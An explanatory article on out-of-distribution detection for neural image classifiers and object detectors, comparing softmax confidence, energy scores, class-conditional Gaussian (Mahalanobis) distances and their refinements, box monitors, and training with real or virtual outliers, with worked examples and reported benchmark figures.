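# Out-of-distribution detection from stored training-feature statistics: class-conditional Gaussians and box monitors

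## Why detectors look at features instead of confidence

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising, while a neural network is in use, inputs that are unlike its training data. These inputs are called out-of-distribution (OOD), and inputs that resemble the training data are called in-distribution (ID). Most of the research concerns images, where an OOD input usually shows an object of a class that the training data did not contain. *VOS* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a driving model, trained to detect objects such as cars and stop signs, that assigns a moose to one of its known classes with high confidence.

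Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call the assumption that test data come from the same distribution as the training data the closed-set assumption. Nothing guarantees that it holds once a system is deployed. There is also no sharp line between in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) data, and Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) acknowledge in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that machine learning defines the concept ambiguously. Experimenters therefore choose what counts as OOD when they design the test. They train on some classes of a dataset and hold back the rest, or they take the unfamiliar images from another dataset.

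### From an image to a class

A classifier is a chain of layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and passes it through a simple non-linear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A layer's neuron values, listed in order, form a feature vector. Feature-based OOD detectors mostly read the last layer before the output. This choice assumes that values near the output are similar for inputs of the same class and different for inputs of different classes, as Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019) state in *Outside the Box*.

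The output layer turns the feature vector into one number per known class, the class score (also "logit"). Each score is again a weighted sum of the features. The softmax function then converts the scores f₁, …, f_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_K))

With three classes and scores of 5, 1 and 0, the first class receives a probability of about 0.976. The probabilities always add up to 1 over the training classes, with no option for "none of these", so the classifier has to assign an unknown object to one of those classes.

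### Why a high probability proves little

Rejecting inputs whose largest probability falls below a threshold can miss unknown objects, because the usual loss does not train the network to give them undecided outputs, such as a third for each of three classes. That loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class. It keeps falling as that probability approaches 1, and it has no term for inputs from outside the known classes. The exponentials also turn a modest lead in score into a large lead in probability. For example, a gap of 4 between two scores makes one class about 55 times as probable as the other.

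Henzinger and colleagues trained a network on three classes of Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale pictures of clothing. They then fed it 1,000 images from each of these classes and 1,000 from a fourth, unknown class. They plotted the three output probabilities for each image as a point on a triangle, where a corner means certainty and the centre means all three classes are equally probable. Images of the known classes landed mostly in the corners or on the edges, and so did images of the unknown class. Rejecting any of the unknown images therefore required a high confidence threshold, and they used 0.9 and 0.99. They raised these values for networks with few classes, since the larger of two probabilities that sum to 1 is never below one half. The method still performed poorly when few classes were known.

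Classifiers were also highly confident on unfamiliar inputs in other experiments. Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and gave it 10,000 clothing images. The top probability was between 0.95 and 1 for around 4,000 of them. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a digit classifier and obtained a mean top probability of 91%.

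Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that ReLU networks give high confidence almost everywhere far from the training data. When an input is scaled up by a factor t, the network eventually behaves like a single linear function, so each class score changes at a constant rate as t grows. The gap between the class with the highest rate and the others keeps growing, so its softmax probability approaches 1. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes preventing this by adding an extra class whose score dominates far from the data. But the theorem does not by itself explain the clothing results, because pixel values are bounded and a photograph of a coat cannot lie arbitrarily far from the training data.

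Confidence still helps to detect OOD inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that OOD inputs tend to receive lower top probabilities than ID inputs, even when both are high. Their network for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, gave a random CIFAR-10 image a higher top probability than a random scene photograph 95% of the time. Confidence helps less when the OOD inputs resemble the training data. For a network that labelled parts of speech in newswire text, the corresponding figure against weblog text was 61%, compared with 50% for guessing. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the weblog text was unusually close to the training distribution.

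### The energy score

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores. Scores of 10, 6 and 5 yield the same probabilities as 5, 1 and 0, although the evidence for every class is stronger. The energy score, which Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed as a replacement for confidence, keeps the overall level:

E(x) = −log( exp(f₁(x)) + … + exp(f_K(x)) )

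In the example the energies are about −10.02 and −5.02. Lower energy means a more familiar input, because ordinary training tends to push down the energy of training inputs. The logarithm of the confidence (the largest softmax probability) equals the energy plus the largest class score. Familiar inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher top score, so adding the two cancels much of the signal. Liu and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image and a picture of a house number that received nearly equal confidence, 1.0 and 0.99, from a network trained on CIFAR-10, but had energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

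Energy is still a function of the class scores alone, which limits what it can detect. The digit classifier of Henzinger and colleagues has 40 neurons in its last hidden layer and, with all digits in training, ten class scores. Each score is a weighted sum of the 40 neuron values, so the feature vector can move in at least 30 independent directions without changing any score, and therefore without changing the confidence or the energy. Neither measure can detect an unfamiliar object that differs from the training data only in those directions. A detector that compares the features themselves with a record of the training features can at least register the difference, provided the features contain it.

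### Object detectors

Much of the evidence comes from object detectors, which find and classify every object in a picture. ("Detector" alone means an OOD detector.) The usual test system is *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015). Its first layers turn the whole image into a map of features. A small network, the region proposal network, slides over this map and, at each position, scores nine reference rectangles of different sizes and shapes for whether they contain an object of any kind. The most promising rectangles go on to a second stage, introduced in *Fast R-CNN* (Girshick, 2015). This stage pools the part of the map inside each rectangle to a fixed size and passes it through further layers to produce one feature vector per region. From that vector, the output layers compute a refined rectangle and softmax probabilities over the known classes plus "background".

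So each object has to be judged ID or OOD separately, and a single street scene can contain both kinds. Unlike a plain classifier, an object detector can label an unknown object "background", but it doesn't do so reliably, as the moose shows. If the first stage proposes no region for an object, that object never gets a feature vector, so no feature-based OOD detector can flag it.

Lee, Park and Kang (2026), in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, give an example of what features can add. Their object detector labelled a giraffe as a horse with confidence 0.96. They measured the distance between its features at an earlier layer and those of the known classes, and ranked that distance among in-distribution detections of similar size and position at the image border. On a scale from 0 to 1, the giraffe scored 0.002 and a real horse scored 0.92. They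 chose this single example to illustrate their method.

The boxes of a box monitor are ranges of feature values, not the image rectangles called "bounding boxes" in object detection. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) uses the term "bounding-box abstraction" for the feature ranges.

### Measuring a detector

Nearly every detector computes a score for how unusual an input looks and rejects inputs that score above a threshold. The most common measures of detector performance are FPR95 and AUROC. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input. It doesn't depend on a threshold, and it ranges from 50% for a detector that guesses at random to 100% for a perfect one.

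Suppose 20 ID inputs receive the integer scores 1 to 20, one each, and five OOD inputs receive 8.5, 15.5, 19.5, 25 and 30. A threshold at 19 accepts 19 of the 20 ID inputs (95%) and two of the five OOD inputs, those at 8.5 and 15.5, so FPR95 is 40%. AUROC is the share of the 100 pairs of one ID and one OOD input in which the OOD input scores higher. The OOD inputs score higher than 8, 15, 19, 20 and 20 of the ID inputs, which gives 82 pairs and an AUROC of 82%.

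A few rare but valid inputs can worsen FPR95 far more than AUROC. If the two strangest ID inputs scored 40 and 41 instead of 19 and 20, the threshold would have to rise to 40 to accept 19 ID inputs. Every OOD input would then pass, raising FPR95 to 100%, while AUROC would fall only to 77%.

FPR95 can improve much more than AUROC, or improve while AUROC gets worse. When Liu and colleagues replaced confidence with energy on a CIFAR-10 network, average FPR95 over six OOD datasets fell from 51.0% to 33.0%, while average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%. On images of textures, FPR95 improved from 59.3% to 52.8%, but AUROC worsened from 88.5% to 85.2%. Neither measure accounts for how rare OOD inputs are. If one input in 1,000 is OOD, a detector set to accept 95% of ID inputs will reject about 50 valid inputs for every OOD input it receives.

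Papers use "false positive" in opposite senses. Henzinger and colleagues count a rejection as a positive, so their false positive is a valid input that the monitor rejects. Papers on object detection, including *BAM* (2024), count ID as the positive, so their false positive is an OOD object that the detector accepts. The "FP" in FPR95 has this second meaning. Using "false alarm" for a rejected ID input and "missed detection" for an accepted OOD input avoids the confusion.

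### Three uses of stored features

The simplest way to use stored training features is to fit a Gaussian to the feature vectors of each class and reject inputs that are too far from every class mean. The distance is scaled by how much the features vary (the Mahalanobis distance). Du and colleagues also fit these Gaussians, but they sample artificial feature vectors, called "virtual outliers", from the low-probability regions and train the network to separate them from real objects by their energy. Henzinger and colleagues instead store only the smallest and largest value of each feature for each class, or for each cluster within a class. Their monitor rejects a prediction when the feature vector falls outside the stored ranges of the predicted class.

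In practice, these methods differ in when they use the statistics. Distance and box methods compare each new feature vector with the stored statistics at run time, and one can add this check to a finished network. Du and colleagues use their Gaussians only during training, to generate virtual outliers. After training, a learned function of the energy decides whether to reject an input, without using the means or covariance. An input far from every class mean therefore fails a distance check by definition, but a network trained with virtual outliers rejects it only if what the network learned from them generalizes to that part of the feature space.

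## Describing each class by a Gaussian and measuring distance

The main advantage of measuring distance to class Gaussians is that it requires little storage, computation or tuning. The detector stores one mean vector per class and a single covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies in training and how the features vary together. For ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, and a network with 1,024 features, this comes to about two million numbers, whereas storing the training features themselves would take more than a billion. One pass over the training data is enough to compute the statistics, and the network needs no retraining. The score is a fixed formula, so the basic form of the method only requires setting the rejection threshold.

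### The formula

Let z_i be the feature vector of training input i and y_i its class. With N_c training inputs in class c and N in total, the class mean and the shared covariance are

μ_c = (1/N_c) · Σ z_i, summed over the inputs of class c

S = (1/N) · Σ (z_i − μ_{y_i})(z_i − μ_{y_i})ᵀ, summed over all inputs

The covariance therefore pools deviations from each input's own class mean. A new feature vector z has the squared Mahalanobis distance

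d_c(z) = (z − μ_c)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

from class c. The detector takes the smallest of these distances over all classes and rejects the input if it exceeds the threshold. When the features are uncorrelated, the formula reduces to a sum of squared deviations, each divided by the variance of its feature. A deviation of a given size then counts for more in a feature that hardly varied in training. If a feature barely varied at all, inverting S becomes numerically unstable, so Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, add 0.001 to each diagonal entry first.

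### Nine vectors

Henzinger and colleagues illustrate their box monitor with a toy network that has two neurons in the monitored layer. The example's nine training vectors also illustrate how the distance works. The means are (0.40, 0.48) for class A and (0.012, 0.318) for class B, and the inverse of the shared covariance is about [350, −66.7; −66.7, 905.6].

| Class | Feature vector | Squared distance to own class mean |
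|---|---|---|
| A | (0.30, 0.45) | 3.92 |
| A | (0.38, 0.51) | 1.04 |
| A | (0.40, 0.48) | 0 |
| A | (0.52, 0.48) | 5.04 |
| B | (0.02, 0.33) | 0.14 |
| B | (0.04, 0.30) | 0.64 |
| B | (0, 0.27) | 2.06 |
| B | (0, 0.30) | 0.32 |
| B | (0, 0.39) | 4.86 |

The largest value, 5.04, can serve as the threshold here, which accepts every training vector instead of the usual 95%. The average squared distance over the training data always equals the number of features, which is 2 for these nine vectors, so a network with 1,024 features needs a far higher threshold.

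A new vector at (0.20, 0.40), roughly midway between the classes, has a squared distance of 17.7 from A and 16.4 from B, so the detector rejects it. Unlike Euclidean distance, this distance depends on the direction of a move as well as its length. Moving 0.1 to the right of A's mean gives a squared distance of 3.5, which the detector accepts, while moving 0.1 upwards gives 9.06, which it rejects.

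The example also shows two weaknesses. First, a shared covariance fits poorly when the classes have very different spreads. The variance of the first feature is 0.0062 in A and 0.00026 in B, and the shared covariance replaces both with 0.0029. A vector 0.1 to the right of B's mean therefore passes with a squared distance of 3.5, although it lies more than six of B's own standard deviations away. Second, the Gaussian fitted to B puts about 41% of its probability on negative values of the first feature, which the network cannot produce because it uses the ReLU. Three of B's vectors have a first feature of exactly 0 for the same reason.

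### Why features might be Gaussian

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, proposed the detector and gave a theoretical reason for expecting Gaussian features. Suppose the features of each class do follow a Gaussian and all classes share one covariance. The probability density of class c at z is then proportional to exp(−d_c(z)/2), and the squared distance expands to

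d_c(z) = zᵀS⁻¹z − 2μ_cᵀS⁻¹z + μ_cᵀS⁻¹μ_c

Bayes' rule turns these densities into class probabilities by weighting each one by how common its class is, then dividing by the sum of the weighted densities. The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels, leaving exactly a softmax classifier whose weights for class c are S⁻¹μ_c. Because Gaussian classes would produce a classifier of this form, Lee and colleagues suggest that the features of a softmax classifier "might" follow such Gaussians.

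Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to a softmax, but so do many other distributions. Multiplying all the class densities by any common function of z, then rescaling them and adjusting the class frequencies, leaves the class probabilities unchanged. The term zᵀS⁻¹z cancels from these probabilities, and it is also what the distance adds to the information in the class scores. Good classification is therefore weak evidence for the part of the Gaussian model that matters most to the detector.

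Lee and colleagues also offered experimental support. They assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean by Mahalanobis distance, and matched the accuracy of the original softmax on three datasets. This shows that the class means are in the right places, but it doesn't test how quickly the training features become sparser away from those means, which is what a rejection threshold depends on.

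### The detector of 2018 and its results

The original detector contains two additions to the basic distance. The first changes the input before scoring it. The detector finds the nearest class ĉ, computes how the squared distance to it changes with each pixel, and moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that reduces the distance:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓ d_ĉ(x))

It then scores x′ instead of x. In the experiments, this widened the gap between ID and OOD images. It requires a backward pass through the network and a second forward pass.

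The second addition combines several layers. An image network's intermediate layers produce a map of values for each feature, and the detector averages each map to a single number. At every chosen layer, it fits class means and a shared covariance and computes a distance. The final score is a weighted sum of these distances, with weights that a logistic regression learns from example ID and OOD inputs. Lee and colleagues found that earlier layers often separated unfamiliar images better than the last one.

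Most of the improvement came from these additions. For a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on photographs of house numbers, FPR95 was 67.5% using confidence and 45.5% using the basic last-layer distance. Adding the perturbation alone reduced it to 7.7%, combining layers alone reduced it to 8.6%, and doing both reduced it to 3.6%. ODIN, an earlier detector that rescales the class scores and perturbs the image, reached 13.5%, which is better than the basic distance.

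Both additions have settings to tune. For the headline results, Lee and colleagues tuned them on 1,000 ID images and 1,000 images from the same OOD dataset they then tested the detector on. A deployed system would rarely have such OOD images. In a second set of experiments, they replaced the OOD tuning images with adversarial ones, made by slightly altering ID images to mislead the classifier. The detector still beat ODIN when both were tuned this way, but its results varied much more between dataset pairs. With a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and house numbers as OOD inputs, its FPR95 rose from 8.1% to 58.1%. The change was small for a network trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10 photographs.

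Lee and colleagues also reported that detection remained effective when they trained on fewer images or gave some of them random labels. Adding a class requires only computing its mean and updating the covariance. When they started with half the classes of CIFAR-100 and added the rest one at a time, their distance classifier scored 40.0% on a combined measure of accuracy on old and new classes, against 32.7% for a softmax layer updated using a similar amount of memory.

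The 2018 results are a poor guide to the detector that later papers call "Mahalanobis", which normally uses only the last layer before the output and omits the perturbation. Kim and Yoon tested this version on a CIFAR-10 network against six OOD datasets. Its average FPR95 was 66.5%, worse than the 51.3% for plain confidence. On CIFAR-100 the figures were 90.7% and 79.9%. It was also a weak baseline in Du and colleagues' object-detection experiments on the photograph dataset PASCAL-VOC.

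### When the features are not Gaussian

Nothing in ordinary training makes features Gaussian, and features that come out of a ReLU can't be exactly Gaussian. The method can still work because a detector doesn't need correct probabilities. The threshold comes from ID data rather than from the Gaussian formula, so the distances only need to rank OOD inputs above ID inputs, which they can do even when the Gaussian fits poorly.

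*Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) shows that the reply holds for some networks and fails for others. It applies the same distance formula to two strong ImageNet classifiers and tests them on NINCO, a set of OOD photographs that contain no objects from the ImageNet classes. The more accurate classifier, a SwinV2 network with 87.1% accuracy, had an FPR95 of 58.2%. A vision transformer (ViT) with 84.5% accuracy, trained with a recipe called "augreg", had an FPR95 of 31.3%.

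Müller and Hein traced the difference to the feature norm, the length of the feature vector. If the features in a class follow a Gaussian with many dimensions, the norm should hardly vary within that class, because high values in some features offset low values in others. For 1,024 independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the norm would be about 32 and typically vary by only 2%. More generally, the squared norm should stay close to the squared length of the class mean plus the sum of the feature variances.

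To test this prediction, they drew artificial feature vectors from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2 and compared their norms with those of the real training features. The artificial norms clustered tightly, while the real ones varied widely within classes, included many extreme values, and had very different averages from class to class. The augreg ViT's feature norms roughly matched the Gaussian model's prediction.

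They also measured how much the spread of each class differs from the shared covariance. For many directions in feature space, they took the relative difference between the class variance and the shared variance, squared it, and averaged the results. The average was 0.26 for SwinV2 and 0.05 for the ViT. The square roots of these averages give a typical difference of about 51% for SwinV2 and 22% for the ViT.

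An example with a single feature shows why this harms detection. Suppose one class has a mean of 10 and a variance of 25, and an equally large class has a mean of 2 and a variance of 1. The shared variance is 13. An unfamiliar input with a value of 0 then has a squared distance of 4/13, or about 0.3, from the second class. An ordinary member of the first class with a value of 15, one standard deviation above its mean, has a squared distance of 25/13, or about 1.9, from its own class. The unfamiliar input therefore looks more normal than the valid one, and no threshold on the distance can reject the unfamiliar input while accepting the valid one.

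In SwinV2, too, inputs with larger norms received larger distances, whether they were ID or OOD. Many OOD images had small norms, so the detector accepted them. Müller and Hein tested the effect of the norm by changing only the length of OOD images' feature vectors. Detection improved when they lengthened the vectors and got worse when they shortened them, which is stronger evidence than a correlation that the norm affects detection.

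The effect also explains some failures on very simple images. A black or single-colour image often activates the network only weakly, which gives it a short feature vector and a small distance. Müller and Hein tested 17 types of synthetic image and counted a type as a failure if the detector accepted at least 10% of its images at the usual threshold. The distance detector failed on 10 types with SwinV2 and on 14 with a ViT pretrained on images paired with text.

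### Dividing by the norm

*Mahalanobis++* is the same detector with one extra step. It divides every feature vector by its norm, both when it estimates the means and covariance and when it scores a new input:

ẑ = z / ‖z‖

On SwinV2, the mismatch between class spreads fell from 0.26 to 0.12, and FPR95 on NINCO fell from 58.2% to 31.3%, level with the augreg ViT. Averaged over 44 ImageNet networks and five OOD datasets, FPR95 fell from 42.5% to 34.9%. The failures on synthetic images disappeared for the three networks that Müller and Hein highlight. False alarms also spread more evenly across classes. With the threshold set to accept 95% of ID images, the ID images that SwinV2 rejected came from 728 of the 1,000 classes, up from 634.

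Three of the 44 networks did worse with normalization: two augreg ViTs, whose norms already behaved as the Gaussian model predicts, and a ResNet-50, whose FPR95 rose from 49.5% to 52.0%. This pattern fits the explanation fairly well, since removing a norm that causes no problem can only discard information.

Normalization brings the features closer to the two assumptions that matter here, that classes have similar spreads and that extreme values are rare. The features are still not Gaussian, because they all have length 1 and so lie on a sphere, whereas a Gaussian with a full covariance spreads through the whole space.

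Normalization also prevents the detector from using a vector's length. In the nine-vector example, (0.80, 0.96) is exactly twice the training vector (0.40, 0.48). Without normalization, its squared distance from A's mean is about 239, far above the threshold of 5.04. After normalization the two vectors are identical, so the detector has to accept both. Müller and Hein's results suggest that normalization usually helps more than it hurts on photographs, but it would hurt detection wherever an unusually long feature vector is the main sign of an unfamiliar input.

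### Subtracting what all classes have in common

Relative Mahalanobis, which *Mahalanobis++* also tests, addresses a different difficulty. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021) introduced it for OOD inputs that closely resemble the training data, such as CIFAR-10 photographs shown to a network trained on CIFAR-100. The method fits one more Gaussian, this time to all training features together, ignoring their labels. As *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection* (2022) sets out, it then subtracts the squared distance to this global Gaussian, d₀, from each class distance:

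r_c(z) = d_c(z) − d₀(z)

The detector uses the smallest r_c as its score. Apart from constants, this compares how probable the features are under one class with how probable they are under the training data as a whole. If an input is unusual in a way unrelated to its class, both distances rise and the subtraction removes the effect. The original tests covered photographs, user requests to a dialogue system and DNA sequences, and AUROC improved by up to 15 percentage points on the DNA data.

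The largest relative distance among the nine vectors is about 3.4. The vector midway between the classes, (0.20, 0.40), lies almost at the centre of the global Gaussian, so its relative distance stays at 16.4 and the detector still rejects it. The vector 0.1 above A's mean, (0.40, 0.58), is nearly the same distance from A as from the global Gaussian, so its relative distance is only about 0.1. The relative detector easily accepts this vector, which the plain detector rejected.

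This cancellation is general. Once the covariance is used to put all directions on a common scale, any direction at right angles to the differences between class means contributes equally to d_c and d₀, because both Gaussians have the same centre and spread there. With K classes, at most K − 1 independent directions can therefore affect the relative distance. For ten classes and hundreds of features, this excludes almost the whole feature space. The exclusion helps if the discarded directions mostly contain variation that ID and OOD inputs share. But it gives up much of the reason for looking at features, which was to detect differences that the class scores miss.

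Results since then are mixed. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) confirms that the plain distance is poor at detecting OOD images close to the training data, and improves both the plain and the relative distance by adjusting the covariance. On ImageNet, however, across the 44 networks of Müller and Hein, subtracting the global distance barely changed average FPR95, from 42.5% to 41.8%. Normalizing the features instead lowered it to 34.9%, while doing both gave 38.9%.

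### Using the distances to the other classes

All of these detectors reduce the list of class distances to its smallest entry. Kim and Yoon looked at the whole list. For ID images, one distance was much smaller than the rest, which were all similarly large. For OOD images, the nearest class stood out less. Their detector, MahaVar, therefore adds the variance of the distances across classes to the normalized Mahalanobis score:

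familiarity(z) = −min_c d_c(ẑ) + α · Var_c[d_c(ẑ)]

Higher values mean a more familiar input, and α sets the weight of the variance. For example, suppose one input has squared distances of 4, 20, 20 and 20, and another has 4, 6, 6 and 8. The earlier detector gives them the same score because their smallest distances are equal. MahaVar gives the first input a higher score because its distances have a variance of 48, compared with 2 for the second.

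Kim and Yoon explain the pattern by neural collapse, a tendency that appears late in classifier training. The features of each class contract towards their mean, and the class means become equally distant from one another. In the ideal case, with K classes whose means are D apart, an ID input has a squared Euclidean distance of 0 from its own class mean and D² from each of the others. The variance of these K values is (K − 1)D⁴/K², while the variance for an input equally far from all class means is 0.

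They prove that ID inputs keep a higher variance than OOD inputs under looser conditions, provided that the OOD features don't point too directly towards or away from any class mean. Nobody can check this condition in advance because it depends on inputs that haven't been seen yet. An unfamiliar object whose features resemble one known class can have the same sharp minimum as an ID input.

On ImageNet, averaged over three networks and five OOD datasets, adding the variance reduced FPR95 from 47.4% to 44.7% and raised AUROC from 87.8% to 88.6%. The variance alone was nearly useless, with an AUROC of 59.9%. The ViT's AUROC rose by only 0.3 points, compared with about 1.2 for each of the other two networks. Its FPR95 was 48.5%, about the same as the 48.4% of the plain distance without normalization or variance. The ViT had 768 features for 1,000 classes, so its class means could not all be equally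 far apart, which takes at least K − 1 features for K classes.

MahaVar also loses some of the simplicity that made the distance appealing. Kim and Yoon chose α by trying 26 values on a validation set that included OOD images. The choice matters, since raising α from 0.05 to 0.2 on the ResNet-50 cut validation AUROC from 92.8% to 89.3%. A version that uses a ratio and has no α did about as well on that network, though Kim and Yoon have no comparable proof for it. On CIFAR-10 the average improved, but FPR95 on house numbers rose from 60.2% to 83.9%.

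Each correction works best on networks with particular features, so it makes sense to examine the features before choosing a detector. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, tried to automate that choice by predicting a shortlist of good detectors from eight measurements of neural collapse taken from the training data. They fitted the predictor on one type of network and applied it to another without using OOD data from the new network. The best detector on the shortlist came 55–80% closer to the best available result than the strongest single detector used everywhere. This comparison favours the shortlist because it uses only the shortlist's best detector, and a user without OOD data would have to guess which one that is.

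## Training the network against generated outliers

Distance detectors leave the trained network unchanged. If the network gives an unfamiliar object almost the same features as a known class, no adjustment to the distance can separate the two. The alternative is to change the training by adding examples of unknown inputs and a loss term that penalizes the network for treating them as familiar, which the usual loss lacks. Nobody can collect examples of everything a network might receive, so this approach works only if learning to reject some unknown inputs also helps the network reject others.

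### Real images as outliers

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, tested this with real data. They fine-tuned trained classifiers on ID inputs together with a large auxiliary set of outliers. For an ID input x of class y and an outlier x′, the loss with K classes is

L = −log p_y(x) − λ · (1/K) · Σ log p_k(x′), summed over the K classes

The first term is the usual classification loss. The term for the outlier is smallest when every class receives the same probability. With three classes, this term is 1.10 if each class gets a probability of one third, and 3.02 if the scores before the softmax are 5, 1 and 0. The weight λ was 0.5 for images.

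For the CIFAR classifiers, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. Hendrycks and colleagues removed any CIFAR images from it and took the OOD test images from other datasets. Outlier Exposure raised the average AUROC of plain confidence from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100. A house-number classifier that had seen only natural images as outliers could also detect quite different inputs, such as emojis and photographed letters.

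*Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) reports that random natural images are not very informative as outliers for MVTec-AD, a dataset of manufactured objects with and without defects. Outlier exposure also has trouble when the anomalies are subtle or the normal data are highly diverse. A scratched bottle looks much more like an intact bottle than a beach does, so training a network to reject beaches probably does little to help it detect scratches.

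Real outliers also take work to collect. They have to be diverse, and someone has to remove every image that shows a known class. Du and colleagues argue that this work can be prohibitive.

### Artificial images

Generating outliers avoids the need to collect them, but training on crude ones doesn't teach a network to detect OOD inputs in general. When Hendrycks and colleagues distorted images with noise and used them as outliers, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and became no better at detecting new OOD inputs.

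A more elaborate method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains one network to produce images and another to distinguish them from real ones. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2018) trains a GAN to produce images near the classifier's decision boundary and trains the classifier to give them low confidence. Hendrycks and colleagues describe this method as more successful than training on noise, but point out that its designers tuned the GAN and the classifier on samples from each OOD dataset in the test.

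In Du and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, the GAN method had an FPR95 of 37.3% with one architecture and 83.7% with another. The energy score, used without outliers, had an FPR95 of 33.0% and 27.4% on the same two architectures.

Du and colleagues concluded that it is better to generate outliers as feature vectors than as images. The GAN they adapted for object detection produces colour images of 100 × 100 pixels, or 30,000 numbers each, whereas the object detector describes each region with 1,024 features. The output layer computes class scores from those features alone, so an artificial outlier doesn't require an image. Their method, Virtual Outlier Synthesis (VOS), draws the feature vectors from the low-probability parts of class-conditional Gaussians.

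### Virtual Outlier Synthesis, step by step

Training on PASCAL-VOC, which has 20 classes, uses no outliers for the first 12,000 of 18,000 iterations, because the features of different classes need time to separate before a Gaussian can describe them. The method keeps a queue of feature vectors for each class, adding vectors from the current batch and dropping the same number of old ones. Each queue holds 1,000 vectors for PASCAL-VOC and 300 for BDD-100k, a dataset of driving scenes, because some BDD-100k classes have few objects.

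In each later iteration, the method computes the class means and the shared covariance from the queues, using the same formulas as the Mahalanobis detector. It then draws 10,000 vectors from each class's Gaussian and keeps the least likely one as the virtual outlier for that class.

The output layer turns each virtual outlier v into class scores, and these give an energy:

E(v) = −log( w₁ · exp(f₁(v)) + … + w_K · exp(f_K(v)) )

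The weights w₁, …, w_K are an addition to the ordinary energy score. The network learns them during training, and they compensate for some classes having many more objects than others. Real objects receive an energy in the same way. A small network φ, with one hidden layer of 512 neurons, then converts the energy into a probability of being ID:

p(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(φ(E(z))))

The outlier loss is the standard logistic loss for telling two groups apart:

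L_out = average of −log(1 − p(v)) over virtual outliers + average of −log p(z) over real objects

If real objects receive a probability of 0.9 and virtual outliers 0.2, the loss is about 0.33. If both receive 0.5, it is about 1.39. The paper derives this loss from a simpler one that counts errors, but prints the simpler loss with its inequalities the wrong way round for a quantity to be minimised. The total loss adds β · L_out to the usual losses for classifying and locating objects, with β = 0.1.

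At run time, the object detector computes p for each object it finds and rejects the object if p falls below a threshold. This step does not use the queues, the means or the covariance.

φ may not add much at this stage either. If φ always increases with energy, p ranks objects exactly as the energy does, so FPR95 and AUROC would be the same without φ. Any improvement over the ordinary energy score would then have to come from the class weights and from changes the outlier loss made to the network.

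### How far out the virtual outliers lie

How far the least likely of 10,000 draws lies from the mean depends heavily on the number of features. With two features, the average squared Mahalanobis distance of a draw is 2 and the largest among 10,000 is typically around 18, so the virtual outlier lies about three times as far out as an average draw. With 1,024 features, the average is 1,024 and the largest is typically about 1,200, so the virtual outlier is only about 8% farther out.

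Virtual outliers in a high-dimensional space therefore sit just outside the bulk of the Gaussian, in random directions, which suits the aim of teaching the network a tight boundary around each class. It also makes the result depend on how well the Gaussian describes the features. Müller and Hein found networks whose features vary far more in length than a Gaussian allows. In such a network, some valid objects could easily lie farther out than the virtual outliers, and training would then push similar vectors in opposite directions.

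### Results for object detection and classification

Du and colleagues trained Faster R-CNN on PASCAL-VOC and on BDD-100k. They took the OOD images from COCO and OpenImages and checked by hand that none contained any of the training classes. The table gives results for the ResNet-50 version, with COCO first and OpenImages second.

| Training data | Detector | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
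| PASCAL-VOC | Confidence | 71.0 / 73.1 | 83.5 / 81.9 |
| PASCAL-VOC | Mahalanobis | 96.5 / 96.3 | 59.3 / 57.4 |
| PASCAL-VOC | Energy | 56.9 / 58.7 | 83.7 / 83.0 |
| PASCAL-VOC | VOS | 47.5 / 51.3 | 88.7 / 85.2 |
| BDD-100k | Confidence | 80.9 / 79.0 | 75.9 / 77.4 |
| BDD-100k | Mahalanobis | 57.7 / 60.2 | 84.9 / 86.9 |
| BDD-100k | Energy | 60.1 / 55.0 | 77.5 / 79.6 |
| BDD-100k | VOS | 44.3 / 35.5 | 86.9 / 88.5 |

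VOS beat the energy score in every comparison, and the object detectors remained as good at finding and labeling known objects. On PASCAL-VOC, mean average precision, the usual measure of this ability, was 48.9% with VOS and 48.7% without.

The Mahalanobis results are harder to interpret. The distance came within about two AUROC points of VOS on BDD-100k but was little better than guessing on PASCAL-VOC. VOS uses Gaussians of the same form, but it still improved on energy for PASCAL-VOC. So a Gaussian that is little use for judging new objects can still produce useful training examples, as long as it places the virtual outliers where rejecting them makes the energy more informative.

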